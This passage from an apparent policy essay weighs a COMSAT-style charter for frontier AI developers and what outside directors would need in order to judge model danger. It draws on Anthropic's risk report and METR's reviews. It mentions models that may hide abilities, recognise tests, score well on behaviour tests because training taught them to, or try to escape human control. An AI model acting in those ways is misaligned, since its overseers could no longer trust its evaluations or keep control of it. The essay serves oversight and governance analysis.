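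The argument about allies is stronger, because the United States needs chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and chips from Taiwan. But Forethought admits that more equal partners may bargain for longer, and that the United States could come to need them less if it built its own industry or bought enough chips first. Unlike the Europeans of 1964, allies whose influence might fade would have reason to demand permanent terms at the start, which would make a quick interim agreement harder.

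Limiting the membership, as Forethought suggests, would help with the military problem but not with governments' lack of experience. Forethought thinks governments might have to hire experts quickly from elsewhere to make up for that. A chartered company's regulator would need such experts too, since it would have to understand the models at least as well as the company's managers did.

### What an outside director would need to see

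Before voting on a release or a pause, a director would have to judge whether a model was dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how difficult that is. The part on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, runs to more than 60 pages and rests on eight main claims. Two of these are that the models probably do not have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely to run through all of a model's behaviour. The listed limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

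METR reviewed this part in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to cut or veto the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's training or safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

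The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These made Jurkovic and colleagues think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A director who had read only the public version could have agreed that the risk was low while trusting the wrong safeguard, a mistake that would matter as soon as the models became more capable.

METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of 15 July had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. A board that waited for such a review might be voting on models the company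 had already replaced.

Even with more access, METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were cuts, but other experts could not check its reasoning.

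An outside director would therefore need to see the full internal report, and the test results and monitoring records behind it, before the company acted. The director would also need independent staff who could repeat some of the tests. COMSAT's presidential directors had no such staff. Without them, a board can end up relying on managers to judge their own work, as USEC's board did when it asked managers whether their laser project would work.

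A presidential director would have an advantage over METR in getting information. Company law normally gives directors access to the company's records, so managers could not simply black out the most useful pages. But directors also owe the company confidentiality, so one who found an alarming test result might be unable to tell the President unless the charter allowed it. METR could at least warn the public that it had seen more than it could publish.

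In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. A charter could fix the last problem by making access a legal duty, and it could cover several developers at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the voluntary pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

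Legal access would not be enough. Cotra points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on a test of its behaviour because training taught it to pass that kind of test. The FCC could check COMSAT's costs against its accounts, but an AI regulator would have to help develop its measurements while using them. That is a good reason to let as many experts as possible see the evidence.

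### Levin's question

In 1965, Levin asked whether COMSAT could be a prototype for handing over other public investments in science. He thought the answer depended on whether the company's internal safeguards and the structure of its industry could combine fast growth with benefits for everyone. If they could not, the Act might become the "subterfuge and sham" that its fiercest critics had predicted.

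COMSAT helped build a worldwide system quickly, and its critics were too pessimistic about that. But the FCC and, later, competitors did much more to spread the benefits than COMSAT's internal safeguards did. Those safeguards were what made COMSAT new, so its record is a weak argument for copying its board. Congress also designed COMSAT to speed up a technology, whereas one of the three decisions in the example is whether to slow one down.

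His question also assumed the government had something to hand over. In 1962 it had rockets and years of publicly funded research, and a company that wanted to use them had a reason to accept unusual conditions. Frontier AI developers already have their own models and own or rent the data centres they need. Congress could impose a charter on them, but to get their consent it would have to offer something they could not easily get elsewhere, such as protection from certain lawsuits or public land and power for new data centres.
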